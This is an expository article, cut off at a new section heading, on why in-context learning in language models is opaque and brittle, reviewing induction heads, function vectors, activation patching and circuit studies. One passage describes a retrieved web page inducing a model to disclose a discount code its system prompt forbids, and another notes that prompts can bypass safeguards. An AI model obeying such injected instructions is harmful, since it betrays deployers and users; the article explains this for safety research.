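# Opacity and brittleness of in-context learning: why its failures are hard to debug or predict

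## What in-context learning is, and what makes it opaque and brittle

In-context learning is when a language model adapts to a task using material in its prompt, without any change to the model. Given a few worked examples, a list of rules or a long document, the model usually produces an answer that fits them. The effect lasts only while the material remains in the prompt. Most products that use language models rely on in-context learning because it lets one general model do many jobs without retraining. But nobody can simply look up what the model took from the material. Edits that shouldn't matter, such as a new separator between the examples, also sometimes change the answer.

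### One prompt, step by step

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, illustrated the idea with a translation task. Lapata, in *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, sets out a prompt of this kind:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
plush giraffe => girafe peluche
cheese =>
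```

The three pairs in the middle are demonstrations, which show the model what to do by giving example inputs with their answers. The last line is the query, which a capable model continues with "fromage".

No line in the prompt explains what the arrow means or whether a French noun should carry its article. The model has to infer both from the examples, which can mislead. A similar prompt in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "the sea" with "la mer" but the plural "oysters" with the singular "huitre". A human reader takes the mismatch for a slip, but the prompt alone doesn't determine how a model will interpret it.

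The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them using its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 (Brown et al.) has 175 billion weights. In-context learning changes only the hidden states, the temporary values the network computes as it processes the prompt, and leaves the weights fixed. The examples in the prompt therefore "act like temporary training data", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

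The output is one score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Lapata gives a worked case. Two film reviews with labels ("Subpar acting", negative; "Beautiful film", positive) come before the unlabelled review "Amazing". The model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.88 and "negative" 0.10, with scraps left over for words like "yes" and "hello". The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, is then ln(0.88/0.10), or about 2.2. Zero would mean that the two labels were equally likely. Since softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, the log-odds is also just the difference between the two logits. If it starts near zero, an edit that shifts the logits only slightly can flip the preferred label.

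Software around the model then picks a token. It may always take the most probable one. Or it may sample, that is, draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case about one run in ten of the film prompt would answer "negative" with not a character changed. The chosen token joins the end of the text and the computation runs again for the next one. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the probability of an answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens, given a context $C$, as

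$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each token depends on the context and on the answer so far, so one odd choice early on can affect everything after it. The context window is the number of tokens that the model can handle at once. GPT-3 had room for 2,048, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations in a typical task. Windows have since grown to as many as millions of tokens.

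Almost all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Attention heads are the components that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. At position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $a_{i,j}$, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted mixture of what it read from those positions to the stream at $i$. Feed-forward blocks between the attention layers transform each position separately. The next-token prediction depends on the stream at the last position, the only one with access to the whole context (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through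 Language Models*, 2026). In the translation prompt, any information the network extracts from the demonstrations therefore has to reach the final arrow through attention heads.

GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 attention heads, or 9,216 heads in all, and uses 12,288 numbers to represent each position. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can split the final logits into a sum, with one term per head, one per feed-forward block and one for the original token. Every term can be computed, but the terms are hard to interpret because each depends on what earlier components added, and a list of over nine thousand terms doesn't explain why the model produced its output.

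### From a few demonstrations to a whole working context

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. An earlier model that took its tasks from the prompt had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues thought that scale might close the gap with fine-tuning. They tested GPT-3 with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot) and with as many demonstrations as the context window would hold (few-shot). Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. The few-shot score was state of the art among models that had no documents to consult, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 struggled even with demonstrations on ANLI, where the model must decide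 whether one sentence implies another.

In the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the model learned a task from the demonstrations or recognised one from training. They suspected that this varied by task. GPT-3 probably had to learn the meaning of an invented word from the demonstrations, whereas it could only have learned French in training. They also listed as a limitation that the model's decisions are "not easily interpretable".

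Demonstrations are one of many kinds of useful context. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use "in-context learning" for any case where earlier material improves later predictions beyond what the current input alone allows. Their examples include plain instructions, explanations added after the answers, and practice problems without solutions. They also cite a prompt that only describes a "masterful French translator" at work, which outperformed simple few-shot prompts.

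What counts as evidence of in-context learning depends on how broadly it is defined. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it originally emerged at around 100 billion parameters (weights), yet Elhage and colleagues found a form of it in transformers with two layers. Both can be right if large models learn new tasks from a few examples while tiny ones only reuse earlier text in a much simpler way. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes how researchers narrowed a definition that originally covered any language model, and calls the general form relatively underexplored. Lampinen and colleagues see a similar gap between theory, which is mostly about demonstrations, and practice, which involves nearly everything else.

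In a deployed product, the context is everything the model reads before it answers. Mei and colleagues write it as $C = \mathcal{A}(c_1, \dots, c_n)$, where the function $\mathcal{A}$ assembles system instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool descriptions, memory of earlier sessions, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The deployer places the system instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. In an agent, a system in which the model works through a task in many steps, the context also accumulates tool outputs and the model's own earlier turns. Someone who types one line into such a product may see only a small part of what the model reads.

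### Four complaints that often run together

People who call in-context learning unreliable may mean different things. One is opacity, which means that we have no account we can inspect of what the model took from its context and how that produced the answer. If the translation prompt yields "le fromage" instead of "fromage", someone running the model can print every number in the computation and still not know which line of the prompt was responsible.

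A model's behaviour is brittle if its answers change greatly after a meaning-preserving change, which is an edit that leaves the correct answer the same. Such edits include typos, paraphrases and, in one of Lapata's examples, a switch from the field names "Input" and "Sentiment" to "Sentence" and "Label". Prompt sensitivity is the measured size of the resulting variation in answers. If the same prompt produces "negative" in one run out of ten, that variation comes from sampling and is not a sign of brittleness. A system can be brittle without being opaque. For example, a spreadsheet import that breaks on a stray comma is brittle, but a programmer can find the comma that broke it.

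Unpredictability concerns how a model will behave in contexts nobody has tried yet. A model may give consistent answers when a prompt is paraphrased and still behave unexpectedly on a new kind of document. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) cites a counting task on which GPT-4 did much worse when the right answer was an uncommon number, such as 83, than a common one, such as 100. People's counting doesn't depend on how common the answer is, so a tester who extrapolates from human performance will guess wrong.

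Poor control means that the model does not reliably follow instructions. For example, a deployer writes in the system prompt that the model must never disclose a discount code, but the model discloses it because a retrieved web page contains a request for it. The deployer may know that this will happen and still have no wording that prevents it. Anwar and colleagues identify the underlying problem as the lack of robust privilege levels within the input. The system prompt, the user's message and the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and attention heads can draw on any part of it.

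Progress on one of these problems doesn't necessarily help with the others. For example, a team that takes a majority vote over ten paraphrases of a prompt may well get more consistent answers without learning anything more about the mechanism that produces them.

### Compared with ordinary software and with fine-tuning

Programmers deal with a bug by reading the code, comparing it with the last version that worked, and adding a test. These methods only partly apply to language models.

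| | Ordinary software | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Source code and each step of a run | Training examples; changed weights, as unlabelled numbers | Full text of the context; hidden states, as unlabelled numbers |
| Version | Code and its dependencies | Dataset, training settings and resulting weights | Model and prompt templates; retrieved text and history only if the deployer logs them |
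| Test | Single functions, then the whole program | One fixed model on examples kept out of training | A sample of contexts, while live ones keep changing |

Elhage and colleagues compare studying a network's internals to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. The comparison makes the network sound a little easier to read than it is, because a compiled program once had source code and a trained transformer never did. Fine-tuned weights are just as hard to read, and Brown and colleagues warned that fine-tuned models can rely on accidental features of a narrow training set. But fine-tuning produces a fixed model that a team can examine before release, whereas with in-context learning the last stage of adaptation happens after release, on material that no tester has seen.

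Mei and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that treating the context as an assembly of parts replaces manual tinkering with systematic debugging of each function that supplies a part. This helps with the pipeline, since an engineer can check whether the search step fetched the right document, but it doesn't extend to what happens inside the model. There, the closest tool to a debugger is context attribution, which estimates how much each part of the context contributed to an output. One method that Ferrando and colleagues describe deletes a token and measures how much the answer's probability changes. Testing is also difficult because free text rarely has one correct wording. Teams therefore often use a model judge, a language model that is itself prompted to decide whether another model's answer is correct or acceptable.

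### The "black-box" argument

Anwar and colleagues identified 18 obstacles to assuring the safety of large language models, and the first on their list is that in-context learning "is black-box". By assurance they mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or does what its developers intend. They argue that assuring the safety of bridges and nuclear reactors would be improbable, if not impossible, without an understanding of the physics. There is no comparable theory of language models, and in-context learning makes this lack more serious because a prompt can change a model's behaviour during deployment. Developers who don't know how this happens can't predict whether some context will bring out a dangerous ability or bypass a safeguard.

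Models can gain new abilities from a prompt. Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt. Testing the same model without that material would have missed the skill. Anwar and colleagues also discuss a proof by Petrov and colleagues that a relatively small transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. If that held for real models, no amount of safety training could rule out a prompt that undoes its effects. But the proof requires hand-crafted weights and unrealistically long prompts, and Anwar and colleagues thought it unclear whether ordinary training would produce such a model.

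A fair reply to the bridge comparison is that doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody knew, because trials showed that they worked. Trial results apply to future patients only as far as those patients resemble the ones in the trial. New contexts are less sure to resemble the tested ones, because products and documents change and some users choose their prompts specifically to defeat the safeguards. The strength of the black-box argument therefore depends on how well test results from some contexts carry over to others, which has to be found by experiment.

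Anwar and colleagues found the theories of their day partial. Some treated in-context learning as matching against patterns from training, others as a learning algorithm that runs inside the network, and the evidence came largely from demonstrations or from toy problems such as linear regression. Studies of single tasks had got further, for instance with function vectors, patterns of activity from a few attention heads that carry a demonstrated task. The eight questions they left open were, in brief:

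1. Can either kind of theory explain the full range of in-context learning?
2. How does it differ from other forms of learning, given that models also adapt to feedback, explanations and patterns of reasoning?
3. Which learning algorithms can a transformer run on its context?
4. Which simplified settings are tractable and still close enough to real language for the findings to transfer?
5. What can a prompt get a trained model to do, and how does that depend on its architecture and training?
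6. Can the study of internal mechanisms yield a general account, including why performance varies with the task and the style of prompt?
7. Which properties of training text give rise to in-context learning?
8. How do training choices, from model size to instruction tuning, strengthen or weaken it, and could developers use them to adjust it?

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory of in-context learning as unsettled even for the simple mathematical functions on which the method reportedly succeeds. The gap most relevant to brittleness is that analyses treating in-context learning as statistical inference assume one fixed, canonical format for the context, so they do not describe what happens when the format varies (*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, 2026).

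## How demonstrations become a task inside the network

Theories of in-context learning describe what a network could compute from its context. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead experiment on trained networks. They change the output of one component while the model processes a prompt and measure how the answer changes. They have found attention heads that copy earlier text, and others that carry a demonstrated task to the position where the model has to answer. The signal that carries the task depends on the prompt's format, which is directly relevant to brittleness.

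### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a travel diary mentions San Antonio and, a few sentences later, reaches the word "San" again. A pair of attention heads can predict "Antonio" in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the token after it. The stream at "Antonio" now also holds the fact that "San" came before.
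2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "San" attends to positions whose stream holds a preceding "San". It copies "Antonio" from there, which raises that token's logit.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. When a token recurs, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. This rule works for any pair of tokens, so the model doesn't need to have seen the pair in training.

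One layer is not enough, because "Antonio" and the second "San" have nothing in common until the first head has copied the first "San" to the position of "Antonio". In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to label an item from a list of item–label pairs. The network was small enough for them to read the algorithm off the weights. They proved that training could change only 19 quantities in a simplified version. In practice, only three of these grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the matching label, and one outputs that label.

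Nobody can read a large model's weights this way, so researchers look for induction heads by testing. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the usual procedure. The model reads a sequence of $N$ tokens twice over, here with $N = 1{,}000$, and each head receives the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is again the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. Position $N+1$ repeats the token at position 1, for example, so position 2 holds the token that came next the first time round. A head that always put all its attention there would score 1.

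Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning using loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. Their score was the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th, so a model that gains more from its context scores further below zero. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period early in training, and the score improved sharply during that period. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Ablating (switching off) the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and they called the overall case circumstantial.

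Plain copying fails once a token has had two different successors. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using a text that links San Antonio to the Alamo and San Francisco to the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and stops at "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights that anyone can download, an induction head in layer 2 attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in layer 19 favoured "Antonio".

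The later head depends on other heads for information about context. Saanum and colleagues ablated a previous-token head in layer 13 and tested the effect on artificial sequences of shuffled chunks. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right chunk. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen models to chance on these sequences. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance.

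Even simple copying involves redundant attention heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) repeated a block of random tokens and measured how much better the model predicted the second copy. The five heads that standard tests flag as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the gain. Related heads provided redundancy for the same job, although switching off any one of them alone had almost no effect. A search that switches off one head at a time will therefore miss part of the mechanism.

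### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Copying can't explain the translation prompt that ends in "cheese", because "fromage" appears nowhere in it. The network has to extract something like "translate into French" from the demonstrations and apply it to a new word. In October 2023, two papers reported a compact internal signal that does this. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) found it in the hidden state at the separator after the demonstrations. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues) traced it to a small set of attention heads and named it a function vector.

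Todd and colleagues used activation patching, which transplants a component's output from one run of the model into another. For the task of giving a word's opposite, the two runs might look like this:

```
Clean run:      hot => cold     big => small    wet =>
Corrupted run:  hot => small    big => cold     wet =>
```

The corrupted prompt contains the same words, but its shuffled answers no longer demonstrate a consistent task. The procedure has three steps:

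1. Run the model on many clean prompts for the task and average each head's output at the last position.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt and note the probability of the correct answer, "dry".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one head's output replaced by its clean average, and note the probability again.

The difference is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\text{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

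Here $\tilde{p}$ is the corrupted prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the head's clean average, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$. If the transplant raises the probability of "dry" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's effect is 0.15. Averaging this effect over prompts and tasks gives a ranking of the heads.

Todd and colleagues took the 10 highest-ranked of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. They summed those heads' average outputs on clean prompts for a task to get the task's function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, at the last position of a prompt with no demonstrations. When they added the antonym vector, the model often completed the prompt with an opposite.

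Averaged over six tasks, including antonyms, country capitals and English–French translation, accuracy rose as follows:

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled answers | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

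These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper demonstrations, so 83.8% is the share of those successes that the vector reproduced, not its accuracy on all queries. The vector also had an effect in ordinary sentences. After *The word "x", means*, GPT-J supplied an antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

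A function vector seems to trigger a task that later layers perform. Adding the vector late in the network had far less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that the layers in between are needed to perform the task. Knowing which components carry the vector therefore leaves much of the computation unexplained.

Function vectors and induction heads have both been proposed as explanations of in-context learning, but the claims were partly about different abilities that share that name. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), found little overlap between the two sets of heads. Ablating function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did. Induction heads matter more for loss over long stretches of text, which Olsson and colleagues had measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning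 in Language Models* (2026) reproduced both results.

Before the heads collect it, the task signal seems to be spread across several positions. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) identified the demonstrated task with 100% accuracy from the hidden state at single positions in Llama-3.2-3B. Yet replacing the state at any one of those positions never switched the model to another task, in any of its 28 layers. Replacing the states at all the demonstrations' answers together switched it in up to 96% of 50 trials. Todd and colleagues had induced tasks through one position, but in prompts whose demonstrations were missing or scrambled, so nothing competed with the added vector. Cheng and Zhang's experiment is small, but it illustrates that, in general, information a researcher can read from a hidden state may have little influence on the answer.

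### The same concept in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether function vectors represent a task independently of its presentation, so that a model would have one internal signal for "opposite" however a user posed the question. The study covered seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in all. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

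They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The function vectors grouped by format. In the larger Llama model, vectors from prompts of the same format had an average similarity of 0.90. But the vectors for the same concept, such as "antonym", were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that do represent a concept independently of format. For each head they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs that shared a concept were more alike, whatever their format. The sum of the best-scoring heads' outputs is what they call a concept vector. The table gives the number of heads that appear both among the top scorers on this test and among those with the greatest causal effect on the answer:

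| Heads compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 20 of each | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Top 100 of each | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

The most influential heads are not the ones that encode the concept most consistently. The two groups are less distinct further down the rankings. In the smaller Llama model, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

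A steering experiment showed how function vectors and concept vectors differ in practice. The prompt gave three antonym pairs, then two English–French pairs, then the word "salty". The larger Llama model favoured the French translation, giving its first token a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. Adding the antonym function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts instead made the beginnings of French words more likely. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format began with a bracketed letter. Concept vectors from all three formats raised "sweet", by 35 to 54 points.

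Concept vectors worked here because the prompt already contained the antonym task. They had minimal effect in prompts without demonstrations, and patching did not identify their heads as causes of the answer. Opiełka and colleagues also transplanted head outputs from one format into another, in case patching within a single format had favoured heads tied to that format. The top five heads again included function-vector heads but no concept-vector heads. They suggest that concept heads may detect the task and pass it on to the heads that execute it, or may be a redundant backup, but their experiments don't settle which.

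These results help explain one kind of brittleness. A model can hold a stable representation of "opposite" while a different signal, tied to the prompt's format, drives its answer. That signal differs between open and multiple-choice questions, so success on open questions is weak evidence of success on multiple-choice ones. The results also limit the earlier finding that function vectors carry over between formats. Todd and colleagues tested their vectors in 20 templates with different prefixes and separators, and considered the results similar to those for the original template. But in GPT-J, average accuracy without demonstrations was 40.0% across the 20 templates, compared with 57.5% for the original, and it varied widely between templates.

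The study leaves open whether a change of vector causes errors. Two orthogonal vectors could both lead to the correct answer, and Opiełka and colleagues did not test whether the distance between them predicts a loss of accuracy. They also did not test small edits, such as a new separator, that have striking effects in behavioural measurements of prompt sensitivity. Some difference in the signal is to be expected with multiple choice, because the model has to compare options and return a letter. But the vectors still grouped by format in a variant where the model returned the chosen word, so the letters alone don't explain the difference.

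### How several demonstrations combine

A function vector averaged over many prompts hides what each demonstration contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked with the vector from a single prompt. They blocked the last position from attending to anything except one demonstration and the query, which gave them a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration $i$. They then tried to rebuild the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

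$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ were the same for a whole batch of prompts, so they could not adapt to each one. Even so, the average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual vectors was at least 0.925. Adding the rebuilt vector to a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the actual vector's effect. This result was not guaranteed, because changing one demonstration can change how much attention all the others receive.

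Demonstrations do not count equally. With ordinary demonstrations, later ones mostly received more attention from the function-vector heads. To test whether content also mattered, the researchers mixed demonstrations that fit several tasks with others that fit only one. "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", but "make → made" fits only the first. In one set of prompts, three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. These three received 32% of the heads' attention to demonstrations when the network had to process each demonstration in isolation, and 61% when it could use earlier demonstrations when processing later ones.

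Further interventions separated the effect of where a head attends from the effect of what it copies. Attention to the informative demonstrations accounted for most of the improvement in the vector, while changes to the copied content sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. For the ambiguous prompts, Wang and colleagues found that attention mainly favoured demonstrations that identify the task, whereas much of the mathematical theory of in-context learning assumes that it favours demonstrations similar to the query. The exception was a capitalisation task in which the query itself contained the decisive clue.

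This partly explains how one demonstration influences the answer. The network can give an ambiguous pair among clear ones less weight in the sum, so a fault in one demonstration need not spoil the whole function vector. But the sum describes only how that vector forms. Later layers turn it into an answer, and the answer need not change in proportion to the vector.

### Heads that work against the answer

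Some heads that respond to demonstrations make the model less likely to give the answer those demonstrations call for. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied them in three small open-weight Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair to label. The rules were either comparisons, such as "the digits add up to more than 7", or tests of divisibility.

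Wang measured each head's effect on the log-odds of the correct label against the wrong one. Heads that raised the log-odds are "writers" and heads that lowered them are "cancellers". Wang found 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles across six combinations of model and rule family, with some heads counted in both families. Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, when tested on 500 new prompts per combination.

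The two groups can mask each other's effects. In the smallest model, ablating the writers lowered the log-odds on the comparison rules by 0.25 and ablating the cancellers raised them by 0.29, but ablating both left the average almost unchanged. Someone who had tested only the combined group would have concluded that these heads hardly mattered.

A head's label describes its role in one task, and that role can change in another. Han-yu Wang took the heads that acted as cancellers for the comparison rules in the smallest model and ablated them on an antonym task. The correct answer's logit fell by 1.56, so the heads had been supporting that answer. On country capitals, the same heads still worked against the correct answer. Deleting the cancellers to improve one task could therefore damage another.

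The models' starting accuracy was only 54.6% to 60.8% with two possible labels, so the study describes models that could barely do the task. Some prompts may also allow more than one answer. Wang's example labels (3,5) and (4,5) as A and (1,2) and (2,3) as B, then asks for the label of (6,3). The rules "sum greater than 7" and "second digit greater than 3" belong to the same family and both fit all four demonstrations, but the first gives A and the second gives B. A head that pushes towards B might therefore be supporting a reasonable alternative. The study also selected its heads differently from Todd and colleagues, so it does not establish that standard function vectors contain the same two groups.

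### A traced circuit: off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, traced the mechanism through several layers for one unusual task. They gave models false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The answer that fits the demonstrations is 7, not the usual 6. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion weights, learned to add the extra 1 to some extent, and did better with more demonstrations.

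They traced the mechanism in Google's Gemma-2 9B, using a form of activation patching that sends a transplanted output along one chosen route through the network. The donor run contained true sums, and a transplant counted as important if it moved the answer from 7 back towards 6. They measured this by

$$r = \frac{F(M', x_{\text{false}}) - F(M, x_{\text{false}})}{F(M, x_{\text{false}}) - F(M, x_{\text{true}})}$$

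where $F$ is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, $M$ the intact model, $M'$ the model with the transplant, and $x_{\text{false}}$ and $x_{\text{true}}$ the prompts with false and true sums. A value of −100% means that the transplant fully restored ordinary addition. One head in layer 39 reached −27% alone.

The circuit that emerged has three groups of heads:

1. At each demonstrated answer, previous-token heads attend to the equals sign just before it. Ye and colleagues think that the network has by then computed the ordinary sum at the equals sign, so these heads can bring it together with the unexpected answer.
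2. At the final equals sign, function-induction heads attend to the demonstrated answers and add the "+1" operation to the residual stream.
3. In the last two layers, consolidation heads appear to combine this with other information to settle the output.

The first two groups resemble an induction circuit, but they carry forward an operation instead of a token. To test the second group, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with the same heads' outputs from the run on true sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

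Even this small arithmetic task was split across several heads, so an engineer who looked at one head would have seen only part of the function. One promoted the input plus one, another suppressed the input minus one, and a third promoted every digit larger than the input. The researchers needed the combined output of nine heads to reproduce "+1" in a simpler prompt.

The same heads contributed to other shifted tasks, such as moving letters two places along the alphabet, and to addition in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. The circuit helped show that the model's method for base 8 addition was faulty. When base 8 and ordinary addition give the same digits, as in 60+16=76, Gemma was right in 93 of 100 trials. When the correct answer differed in both digits, as in 13+35=50, it was right in 16. When only the last digit differed, as in 25+16=43, it was right in 14. The model seems to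 have learned to add a small correction but not when to apply it, which a single accuracy figure for all three cases would have hidden.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a head and a task, because the intervention changed the answer as predicted. But the circuit did not fully pass the researchers' own tests of whether it was complete and faithful to the model's behaviour. They found similar heads in three other models, though in varied forms. In Llama 2 7B, the function-induction heads were entirely different from the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found there. The same model can therefore use different sets of heads for different tasks, which makes it hard to give one general account of which heads do what.

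### How much of ordinary prompting this covers

None of these experiments directly tests a current frontier system. Activation patching requires access to hidden states, which outside researchers don't have for the leading closed models. The largest models tested are Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights each, and Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, all less than half the size of GPT-3. Of the 2026 studies, Opiełka and colleagues' used the largest models. Wang and colleagues' largest model had 27 billion weights, and Han-yu Wang's had 1.4 billion.

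Function vectors give some reason to expect continuity as models grow. They worked in both the smallest and largest models Todd and colleagues tested, and reproduced more of the largest model's performance than of the smallest's. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that induction becomes more complex as layers and feed-forward blocks are added, even if the core principle survives. Network design also affects how much a model relies on induction heads. The work on depth growth and looping found heavier reliance in models that gain layers during training, or reuse the same layers, than in a standard model.

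The choice of tasks limits the evidence more than model size does. Most of the evidence concerns questions with a single correct word, letter or number. Even on such questions, Dong and colleagues' *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found uneven results. Adding a task vector to prompts without demonstrations gave accuracies between 62% and 85% on factual, algorithmic, translation and linguistic tasks, but only 42% on bijections, which are one-to-one pairings. The models also did worse on bijections when given ordinary demonstrations, so the task's difficulty explains some of the gap.

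Longer answers have been studied less. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trained vectors directly instead of extracting them from attention heads, with promising results on a task whose answers were several tokens long. Transfer between tasks was still limited by how much their possible answers overlapped. A vector that prompts a general way of answering is also much less specific than the content of a legal summary or a computer program.

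Davidson and colleagues, in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from demonstrations. The two kinds of vector drew on sets of attention heads that only partly overlapped, and using both brought complementary benefits. An account based on demonstrations alone therefore misses part of what happens when a user asks for something without giving examples, which is the more common way to use a chatbot.

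Attention patterns give a rough idea of how much attention heads do besides induction. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified where all 1,024 heads of the open-weight model Mistral-7B direct their attention, excluding "sinks", tokens that absorb attention when a head has nothing useful to copy. Induction, other copying and structural operations together accounted for about a tenth of the remaining attention, and reading distant content for under a fifth. These shares do not support the idea that induction is most of what attention heads do, though they do not measure influence on the answer, since a head can draw decisive information from a position that gets little attention.

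None of these studies estimates what fraction of ordinary prompted behaviour its circuits explain. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) found that the sites carrying a demonstrated task form sparse circuits that differ from task to task. Sparsity makes a circuit easier to study once someone has found it. But because the circuits differ, mapping the one for antonyms cannot replace mapping those for a customer-service conversation, with its system prompt, retrieved documents and replies many sentences long.

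## What a model takes from its demonstrations: labels, choice and order

Circuit studies locate the components a model uses to perform a demonstrated task, but they do not establish which features of the demonstrations matter: the answers, the kind of input, the set of possible labels or the order of the examples. Researchers test this by giving models demonstrations with random, reversed or redefined answers, and by reordering correct demonstrations. The results vary with the model, the task and the number of demonstrations, and no current theory predicts all of them.

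### Recognising a known task or learning a new one

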